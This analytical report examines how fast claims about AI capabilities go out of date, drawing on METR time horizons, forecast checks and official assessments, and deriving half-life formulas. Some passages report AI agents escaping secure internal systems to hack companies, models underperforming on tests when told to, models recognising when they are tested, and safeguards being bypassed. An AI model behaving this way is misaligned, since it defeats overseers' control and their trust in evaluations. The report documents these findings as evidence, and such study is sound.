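Suppose the benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours, the real-work horizon is 12 minutes, and both double every four months. The claims "AI can't reliably do 13-hour benchmark tasks" and "AI can't reliably do 24-minute real tasks" will then both become false in about four months. Claims about tasks just beyond what AI can do now age equally fast in both settings, even though the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long.

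The gap does matter for a claim about a fixed length of task. On these assumptions, AI would start to reliably complete eight-hour benchmark tasks in about a month, and real ones 20 months later. That delay stays the same however long the trend continues. If the real-work horizon doubled only every 19 months, as in the last row of the table, it would take more than eight years to reach eight hours.

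METR found similar exponential trends across fields, even where time horizons were much shorter. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models see poorly. If horizons double every four months, this kind of computer use lags software by 21 to 27 months.

This is good evidence that levels can differ widely even when growth rates don't. It is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on judgment, because METR's method, which it used in every field, requires tasks that testers can time and score. Task length also doesn't always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's chance of success. A time horizon may not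 be a very meaningful measure for work like that.

Errors in METR's human completion times also mostly affect the level of models' time horizons rather than how fast they grow. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed their doubling time.

Naam argues that growth is slower too. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The table supports this at 80% success but not at 50%, where the doubling time of five months is only slightly longer than METR's recent estimates of about four. Agents may have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks while hardly improving at finishing short ones reliably.

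On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If they really differ in OpenAI's daily work, claims about reliability will stay accurate much longer than claims about what agents can sometimes do. But Naam's comparison covers only four months, and impossible tasks would keep the 80% horizon low no matter how much the agents improved.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could bias these growth rates in either direction. Researchers may have learned to choose tasks that suit agents, which would make progress look too fast (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). They may also have started delegating harder work of the same length, which would make progress look too slow. OpenAI's September report somewhat supports the second possibility, because researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year.

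Anthropic's internal figures suggest that real work can change quickly. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself, and the share reflects staff's willingness to delegate as well as the model's ability. Even so, the claim that AI hardly ever leads research work at Anthropic became false within six months.

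The evidence for a lower level is strong, since METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI all found it in different kinds of work. Slower growth has much less support, and the best evidence for it concerns high reliability at one company over a few months.

### More code, but not many more releases

Claims about AI's effects can stay true for longer than claims about its abilities, even if real-world ability keeps pace with benchmarks. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

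A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) while nothing else changes, releases become 1.3 times as frequent. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the figure would be only about 1.6, because people would still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to users. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the result, and 180% was the largest increase in coding, not the average, so the real bottlenecks could be different.

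Under this model, the claim "AI has raised software releases by less than 60%" would stay true no matter how much coding alone improved. It would become false only once AI, or a change in how companies work, sped up the other steps.

OpenAI warns of a similar problem in its own research. Its staff wrote more code and ran more experiments in 2026, but the company is unsure how either relates to research progress. Researchers also had more computing power, which could explain some of the extra experiments. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

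Checking results may be one such bottleneck. OpenAI published AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

### Which claims the objection protects

Claims about whole jobs are the best protected from going out of date. Jobs combine many tasks, so "AI can't replace an Epoch AI researcher" stays true until models can do the hardest essential part, even if they can already do easier parts such as making charts. Claims about productivity, employment or economic growth are also well protected, because they depend on how quickly organisations change. A claim that agents can't yet do some kind of office work reliably without supervision should last longer than benchmark trends imply, though possibly by less than two years.

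The objection barely applies to claims about work that a program can check. "AI can't prove this theorem" and "AI can't write a program that passes these tests" describe the same kind of task as the benchmarks, so they should age about as fast. The objection doesn't hold for figures from real workplaces either. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so anyone who quoted the March figure in October gave half the current rate.

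It also does little to keep claims that AI is safe because it can't do something dangerous from going out of date. Someone attacking a computer system can usually tell whether an attempt worked, and may be able to try again. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at a simulated network attack only three times in ten. An employer might reject a system with that success rate, but an attacker might need only one success. For this kind of risk, the horizon at a 50% success rate, or an even lower one, is more relevant than the 80% horizon Naam uses.

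## Which statements have gone out of date first, and which have lasted?

Statements that AI can't do something have gone out of date first, along with exact figures for how well it performs. Statements about what AI has already done have mostly lasted, and so has the observation that AI hasn't yet had a large effect on employment or economic growth. The evidence comes from a few small checks, several of them by forecasters assessing their own work.

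### Four types of claim

Iacono sorts claims about generative AI into four types by how easily a new model or product change can make them outdated.

| Type of claim | Examples | Expected speed of ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard positions, "AI can" and "AI can't" | Fast after a major new model or a change in the test set-up |
| Deployed-system behaviour | Refusals, tool use, speed, cost | Fast when the product, the way of accessing it or the company's policy changes |
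| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of mistake, effects of how a prompt is worded | Varies, because a pattern can persist while the score changes |
| Human and institutional effects | Trust, learning, adoption, ways of working | Often slower, but still dependent on the model |

Iacono developed this proposal from his audit of 40 papers and reports. The audit recorded how old the tested models were but not how long any conclusion remained valid, so it did not measure how quickly claims go out of date. It is also unknown whether two reviewers would sort the same claims in the same way, which he lists as a question for future research.

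Statements about how a deployed system behaves are a separate type because that behaviour can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic has said it may pass requests that trigger Claude Fable 5's safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic made those safeguards more sensitive, some of the answers in a study of how Fable 5 responds to questions about viruses could come from Opus 4.8.

Error patterns are harder to predict. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on realistic web-search questions, but the statement "language models sometimes make up facts" was true of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on that report, so it is a good source of official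 statements to check later in this section.

### "AI can" and "AI can't"

Iacono puts "AI can" and "AI can't" in the same fast-ageing group, but they go out of date in different ways. "AI can do X" is true if even one system does X, so later releases seldom make it false. "AI can't do X" covers every system and every way of setting it up. People reading it a year later will apply it to models that didn't exist when the author wrote it, and a single success by any of those models makes it false.

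According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that take a person an hour or more, while the best models of mid-2025 succeeded over 40% of the time. "AI can't do hour-long software tasks" was a fair summary in late 2023 but was false less than two years later. "AI can do some hour-long software tasks", written in mid-2025, is still true, although it now badly understates what models can do.

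Claims that AI "can" do a task sometimes turn out to be false or stop being true. The original success may have come from a leaked answer, as may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, or from a bug in the test. A developer may also withdraw the only model that could do the task. "Can reliably" is a much stronger claim than "can", and one success in three attempts supports only "can".

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 offer a small test of how quickly claims about what AI can't do go out of date. In January she chose two tasks in each of five fields, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Each can be read as a claim that AI couldn't yet do the task in January. She checked them on 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

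| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: not done, but close | A film of festival standard, over ten minutes long: not done |
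| Game design | A simple two-hour story game: probably done | A ten-hour text game as good as the best: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

Within seven months, three of the ten claims had been overturned, counting one that had only probably been. A fourth had been overturned in substance. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs that a computer could check, but people told Cotra they doubted that it could write up the results well enough for a journal. Her probabilities implied that about five claims would be overturned by the end of December, so the total was not very surprising. She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

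Progress varied by field more than the total shows. AI was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics but roughly on schedule in organising and video. A program can check a proof in minutes, whereas organising a wedding takes months of dealing with caterers and guests. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, so claims that AI can't do less clearly defined work may last longer than these did.

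Some of the verdicts are also less certain than others. The two AI models disagreed about the birthday party. For the wedding, the evidence is that Cotra would expect to have heard if AI had planned one from start to finish.

### Forecasts that proved too low

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within two months, that seemed too low to her. In March, she pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and four of them reliably. Each of the 19 would take a person more than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

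Press reports in November put the horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. This suggests that her January median was too low, the top of her range was about right, and her March guess was too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Of the five formal forecasts that he had made since August 2025, three were within his stated range or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. Both misses were benchmark scores:

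- On FrontierMath, models passed the 32% that he had expected for the end of 2026 a year early, within about four months of his forecast.
- He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 53% a year before that date.

Other forecasters did worse on the same questions. Most expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

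Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread low scores. Near the bottom of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect another two points next year.

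Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for 2025 with the results and found most of them close. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The FrontierMath score then more than doubled in nine months, so even an accurate forecast goes out of date once its target date has passed.

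One prediction in Todd's review did last. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. But superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

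### Does AI slow programmers down?

METR's best-known finding about people was that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. It's a useful test of Iacono's fourth type because claims about how people work are supposed to last longer than test scores.

The programmers worked on open-source software. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

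METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took when developers could use AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
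| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the figures don't establish a speed-up. But METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did participate, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

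METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR's update calls these data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer, suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration", although it also warns that the method has become unreliable. The update's wording fits the intervals better. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate was 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

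The effect may be much larger inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies coding agents have at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. It is also based on the amount of code, which can rise much faster than finished output, as the study of software releases in the previous section found. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

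It is still true that AI slowed these developers by 19% in early 2025, but the broader claim that AI slows experienced programmers down lost its support within eight months of the end of the first experiment. Nobody has a good number to replace it with yet. Iacono's fourth type therefore includes claims that age quickly. How much time an AI tool saves depends directly on how good the tool is, while national employment also depends on hiring, budgets and what customers want, so a new model is less likely to make the employment claim out of date.

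### Eight official statements, checked

Official assessments are a harder test than forecasts, because governments rely on them and many experts have reviewed the wording. The table below shows how eight statements from the two reports already introduced have held up. Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. AISI published its report in December 2025, covering models released up to October.

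The statements come from the reports' summaries and section headings. Each had to describe the present, be specific enough to turn out wrong, and have later evidence bearing on it. Where several statements made much the same point, the table includes only one.

The statement by Bengio and colleagues that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control was the hardest to judge. They define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In August, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal systems and hacked into companies. An escape like that doesn't meet the definition if the developer can still shut the agents down, but it makes the statement harder to defend.

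| Statement | Report | Status | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably does some coding tasks that take people half an hour | Bengio and colleagues | Outdated in its number | Three hours by April 2026 (Todd) |
| AI has reached gold-medal level on Mathematical Olympiad questions | Bengio and colleagues | Standing | Perfect scores in July 2026 (Planned Obsolescence) |
| The length of cyber tasks AI can do doubles about every eight months | AISI | Outdated in its number | 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026 (AISI) |
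| Models still struggle with realistic cyber challenges that have several stages | AISI | Overturned | A model completed both test networks, after April 2026 (AISI) |
| There is no effect on overall employment so far | Bengio and colleagues | Standing | No large effect by October 2026 (Todd) |
| Risk: models more often recognise when they are being tested | Bengio and colleagues | Standing | Models are typically aware of tests, early 2026 (METR) |
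| Risk: it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more | Bengio and colleagues | Standing | Gains for both sides, after April 2026 (AISI) |
| Risk: current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Bengio and colleagues | Standing, but weakened | Agents escaped and hacked companies, reported in August 2026 (Hiscott and colleagues) |

One of the eight statements is now false, and two more include a wrong number. The two that most resemble "AI can't" have held up worst, since later events overturned one and weakened the other. The two "AI can" statements are still literally true. Models can do half-hour coding tasks, but two months after publication, a reader who took half an hour as the limit would have been wrong by a factor of six.

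AISI's report states the doubling time more cautiously in its body than in its summary. In the body, AISI calls eight months an estimated upper bound, and 4.7 months is consistent with that. The summary says only that the length of tasks is doubling roughly every eight months, and that statement has gone out of date.

The statement "AI struggles with multi-stage attacks" no longer holds for AISI's two simulated company networks, since the later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attacks on both. But the networks had no active defences and the model started with access to them, so it is still unknown whether AI could succeed against a well-defended company.

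The evidence that statements still stand varies in strength. Todd found no large effect on employment, which is weaker than the original claim of no effect. Bengio and colleagues also mention signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing, and that decline could go unnoticed in overall employment figures for years. METR's remark about models recognising tests came within weeks of the report, so it confirms the statement but doesn't show that it lasted long.

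These eight statements are examples and don't provide an estimate of how quickly official claims fail. The selection rule favours topics that somebody had a reason to retest, and AISI retests hacking often because AI hacking ability changes quickly. The rule also excludes several important statements because they lack comparable later evidence, such as AISI's finding that it could get round the safeguards of every system it tested and the statements by Bengio and colleagues about biological weapons. A different choice of eight could easily have given one failure or five.

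### Why risk claims age differently

The risk from a dangerous capability also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards work, how well the targets defend themselves and whether anyone intends harm. These factors change at different rates, and some changes reduce the risk, so a risk claim can become too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Public access to a model can change in days. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about hacking. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June and restored access on 1 July. The statement "The public can use Fable 5" was therefore true, then false, then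 true again within about three weeks, without any new advance in what AI could do.

Safeguards take longer to improve, but they can still change a great deal between releases. AISI tried to make two models, released six months apart, answer forbidden questions about biology. An expert needed ten minutes to get round the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. So a "can" claim, "an expert can get round the safeguards in ten minutes", did go out of date with the second model, because developers try to fix this kind of weakness.

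More capable models aren't automatically better protected. In data from a public competition, AISI found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Most of the variation seems to come from how much effort a company puts into defence. Protection has also improved more slowly outside biology and for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

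A new model can be more capable than the last one and still pose less risk. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, and the model then completes the attack 30% of the time. The overall chance of success is 15%. If the next model completes the attack twice as often, 60% of the time, but its safeguards stop 90% of attackers, the overall chance falls to 6%.

This works only if attackers have to use the new model. If an open-weight model can also complete the attack 60% of the time, attackers can use that instead, and the strong safeguards make little difference. AISI expects this to happen eventually with most capabilities, because the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. It thinks safeguards mainly give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", before a capability becomes cheap and widely available.

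How much that time helps depends on what defenders do with it. They have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software weaknesses. If they fix those weaknesses before attackers exploit them, better AI could make some networks safer. Organisations that are slow to install fixes may face more danger, so the claim that AI has increased the risk from hacking could be true of one company and false of another.

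The intent to use AI for hacking already exists, since Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments use it in their operations. For AI systems that act on their own, the equivalent of intent is what they tend to do without instructions. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models had reasoned about doing so unprompted, and found none. A change in training could make that finding out of date even if the next model were no more capable.

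## How does a rate of progress translate into the lifespan of a statement?

How long a claim about AI systems stays true depends on how fast they improve, measured by the doubling time $D$, and on how much they must improve before the claim becomes false. A claim that becomes false once models are eight times better lasts three doubling times, while one that becomes false once they are 10% better lasts about a seventh of a doubling time.

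No published study has calculated how long claims about AI last from the rate of progress, so the calculations below are original to this report. They use three doubling times for METR's time horizon: 7 months from METR's first paper, 4.3 months from version 1.1 of its tasks, and 3.6 months from press accounts of the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

### Reported numbers

If the best model's time horizon is $h_0$ when a report comes out, then after $t$ months the horizon is

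$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

If the time horizon doubles every $D$ months, a figure that was correct $t$ months ago is now too low by a factor of $2^{t/D}$. After a year, that factor is 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months, 6.9 for 4.3 months and 10.1 for 3.6 months. A horizon of five hours would therefore grow in a year to about 16, 35 or 50 hours, respectively.

How long the number remains usable depends on how much error a reader can accept. If the doubling time is $D$ months, the number is off by a factor of $k$ after $D \log_2 k$ months. When $D$ is 4.3, it is off by 10% after 18 days and by a factor of two after 4.3 months. The 10% standard is too strict to be useful here, because METR's estimates have been uncertain by a factor of two or more.

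Two numbers from the same study can go out of date at very different rates. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. An output counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a 22-fold increase in a year. But the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, so a reported failure rate of 40% would still be about 30% a year later.

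Both figures can be right because success in this study hardly depended on task length. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, so a small improvement in success lengthens the time horizon considerably. An estimate of how long a figure will stay current should therefore use that figure's own growth rate.

### Claims that AI can't do something

The claim "AI can't do tasks of length $H$" becomes false when the time horizon reaches $H$. Setting $h(t) = H$ and solving for $t$ gives the claim's lifespan $L$:

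$$L = D \cdot m, \qquad m = \log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

Here $m$ is the margin, the number of doublings between the best current model's level and the level in the claim. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 5 hours and the claim is that AI can't do 40-hour tasks. The margin is three doublings (10, 20, 40), so the claim lasts 21, 12.9 or 10.8 months if the doubling time is 7, 4.3 or 3.6 months, respectively.

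Here, "can't" means that the model succeeds less than half the time. With a success curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a model with a 5-hour horizon already succeeds on about 11% of 40-hour tasks, so the claim "AI never completes a 40-hour task" would be false from the start. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the claim "AI can't do 40-hour tasks reliably" has a margin of five doublings instead of three and would last 35, 21.5 or 18 months, depending on the doubling time.

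The formula suits tasks like METR's, where success falls steeply as tasks get longer. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the success rate on those 40-hour tasks would rise from 11% to 46% within a year. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the success rate at any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. A claim about ordinary text-based work therefore becomes less accurate gradually, and any date given for when it stops being true depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

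An error in the current horizon can matter more than an error in the doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's confidence interval for the post-2023 doubling time as 107 to 161 days, which puts the lifespan of the 40-hour claim between 10.5 and 15.9 months. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered could make the current horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is 1.2 doublings, which would lengthen or shorten the lifespan by about five months. But if the 40 hours come from the same flawed timings as the horizon, the error cancels out.

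The choice of tasks can make an even bigger difference. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, puts it at 37.7 hours (95% confidence interval 21.6 to 62.4). The 40-hour claim would last seven and a half months from that model's release on METR's figures, and less than two weeks on WeirdML's. The formula therefore needs a horizon measured on tasks similar to those in the claim.

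### How well does the formula fit actual releases?

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. That increase is $\log_2(12/5) = 1.26$ doublings, which should have taken 8.8, 5.4 or 4.5 months, depending on the doubling time used. Anthropic released the two models about two and a half months apart.

Measurement noise could explain the whole discrepancy. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a 5-hour horizon would have grown to about 7.5 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model. Cotra points out that METR had to guess human completion times more often for its longest tasks. METR has also revised its estimate for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the original figure was about 14.5 hours, which would have put the expected gap at 6.6 months instead of 5.4.

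Progress also comes in jumps, because developers release models on particular days. The WeirdML figures show how uneven these jumps can be. The table applies the formula with WeirdML's doubling time of 4.8 months.

| Step | Time horizon | Formula | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 8.2 months | 3 months |
| o1-preview to o4-mini | 6.2 to 8.4 hours | 2.1 months | 7 months |
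| o4-mini to GPT-5 | 8.4 to 14.5 hours | 3.8 months | 4 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 to 37.7 hours | 6.6 months | 6 months |
| All four steps | 1.9 to 37.7 hours | 20.7 months | 20 months |

The 4.8 months came from a fit to this series, so the close match over all four steps isn't independent evidence for the formula. The individual steps are more informative, and two of the four were off by about five months. The formula is a reasonable guide for a claim with a margin of four doublings but a poor one when the margin is only one doubling, because a single release can overturn the claim.

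On a perfectly smooth trend, the two effects of release timing on a claim's lifespan would roughly cancel out. The best available model is usually some weeks old when someone writes a claim, so the trend has already moved past that model and the claim has less time left than the formula gives. But the claim stays true until a developer releases a model that passes the threshold, which adds some weeks after the trend crosses it.

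A reader may also learn late that a claim no longer holds, because METR publishes measurements of some models well after their release and does not measure others at all.

### From single claims to a whole report

A report contains many claims with different margins. Its half-life depends on how those margins are spread out, and the simplest case is an exponential distribution, in which small margins are common and large ones are increasingly rare. If the mean margin is $M$ doublings, the share of claims with a margin above $m$ is $e^{-m/M}$. After $t$ months, models have improved by $t/D$ doublings, and only claims with a larger margin than that still hold:

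$$S(t) = e^{-t/(DM)}$$

Setting $S(h) = 1/2$ gives the half-life:

$$h = D \cdot M \cdot \ln 2$$

If the mean margin is two doublings, the half-life is 9.7 months when the doubling time is 7 months, 6.0 months when it is 4.3 months, and 5.0 months when it is 3.6 months. With a mean margin of four doublings, each half-life would be twice as long.

This is the constant-risk formula from the first section, although each claim in the set has its own expiry date, $D \cdot m$, rather than a constant risk. The set still decays at a steady rate because the claims with the smallest margins fail first. After one doubling, every surviving claim has lost one doubling of margin, but the survivors' average margin is again two doublings.

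Other distributions don't have this property. The table shows what share of claims would still hold with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The mean margin is two doublings in every column.

| Months | Exponential margins | Margins spread evenly from 0 to 4 | All margins exactly 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 83% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| 9 | 35% | 48% | 0% |
| 12 | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| 18 | 12% | 0% | 0% |

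If all the margins are equal, every claim fails after 8.6 months, so the claims have no constant half-life. If the margins are evenly spread, half of the claims fail in the first 8.6 months and half of the remainder fail in the next 4.3, so the half-life isn't constant in that case either.

There is some reason to expect exponential margins. Suppose the task lengths that claims mention follow a power law, so that the share of claims about tasks longer than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-k}$. Each doubling of $x$ then multiplies that share by $2^{-k}$, which makes the margins exponential and the half-life $D/k$. The half-life equals the doubling time $D$ only if $k$ is 1, which corresponds to a mean margin of 1.44 doublings.

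*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates such a $k$, called a tail index, from the human completion times of 96 METR tasks. But those times depend on which tasks METR chose to build, and people writing reports may choose quite different thresholds. If they choose round ones, such as a day, a week or a month, claims that share a threshold would go out of date together.

Claims would fail in clusters even without round thresholds. Suppose the margins of a report's claims are exponentially distributed and average two doublings. If METR's estimates for both models were exact, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have overturned 47% of the claims on a single day. On a smooth trend with a doubling time of 4.3 months, about a quarter would have failed over the time between the two releases.

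This applies only to claims that a better model can make false. Suppose 30% of a report's statements describe past events and never expire. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and a mean margin of two doublings, half of the report's statements would have become false after 10.8 months, compared with 6.0 months if all of them could expire.

### If progress speeds up or stalls

The formulas assume that $D$ stays constant. If models suddenly start improving twice as fast, every remaining lifespan halves, and so does the half-life. A steady acceleration has a less uniform effect. If each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before, a claim with a margin of $m$ lasts

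$$L = D\,\frac{1-r^m}{1-r}$$

The table starts from a doubling time of 4.3 months and compares a constant pace with doublings that each take 10% less or 10% more time than the last ($r = 0.9$ or $1.1$).

| Margin | Constant pace | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 4.3 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 3 doublings | 12.9 months | 11.7 months | 14.2 months |
| 10 doublings | 43 months | 28 months | 69 months |

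The choice between these assumptions hardly affects how long claims close to the frontier last, but it greatly affects claims with large margins. In the speeding-up case, no claim about task length could last longer than 43 months, whatever its margin.

For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that constant doubling fitted the data much better than this kind of accelerating curve. Those data end before the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution to research is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts. If AI is the main cause of the speed-up, better models could speed progress up further, and Cotra warns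 that the effect could compound very quickly. In that case, it is risky to assume a constant doubling time for any claim meant to last several years.

Very long tasks may also need fewer doublings than their length suggests. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one (about a working year) takes 5.6 doublings, or two years at 4.3 months each. But in her March essay, Cotra suggests that most year-long software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If AI managers could split up such a project well enough, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might finish it. The claim "AI can't do a year-long project" could then become false after about one doubling. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project.

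Progress could also slow down. Mertens and colleagues treat their extrapolation as a particularly fast scenario, because developers may run into limits on computing power, and hardware and algorithms may improve more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen from 4.3 to 9.3 months, and the half-life in the example from 6 to 13 months. The real slowdown might be greater, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

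If progress stalled completely, the half-life formula would stop working. If growth ended after one more doubling, 61% of the claims in the example would stay true indefinitely. METR's trend can't show where such a ceiling might be. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The margin is the missing measurement

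The half-life depends as much on the mean margin as on the doubling time, but published estimates exist only for the doubling time, and they differ by a factor of two. The mean margin could easily be half a doubling in one report and five doublings in another. At 4.3 months per doubling, those margins give half-lives of six weeks and 15 months. The mean margin of two doublings used in the examples is only an illustration.

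The limited evidence suggests larger margins. METR tends to build tasks that it expects models to manage in one or two years, which is 2.8 to 5.6 doublings away. AI managed three or four of Cotra's ten test tasks for 2026 within seven months, which would imply a mean margin of roughly three to five doublings if margins were exponentially distributed. However, METR and Cotra deliberately chose tasks at a certain distance from what AI could do, which people writing official reports usually don't do.

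Researchers could measure the margins in an existing report without waiting for its claims to fail. For each claim, they would record the task length and success rate that would make it false, then look up the best model's horizon on similar tasks at the evidence cut-off. Claims that don't mention a task length would need another scale, such as a benchmark score or points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a growth rate for that scale. Some margins would be negative because a model newer than those tested had already passed the threshold. An exponential distribution can't include negative values, so researchers would have to count those claims separately as false from the start.

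## How often would an assessment need updating?

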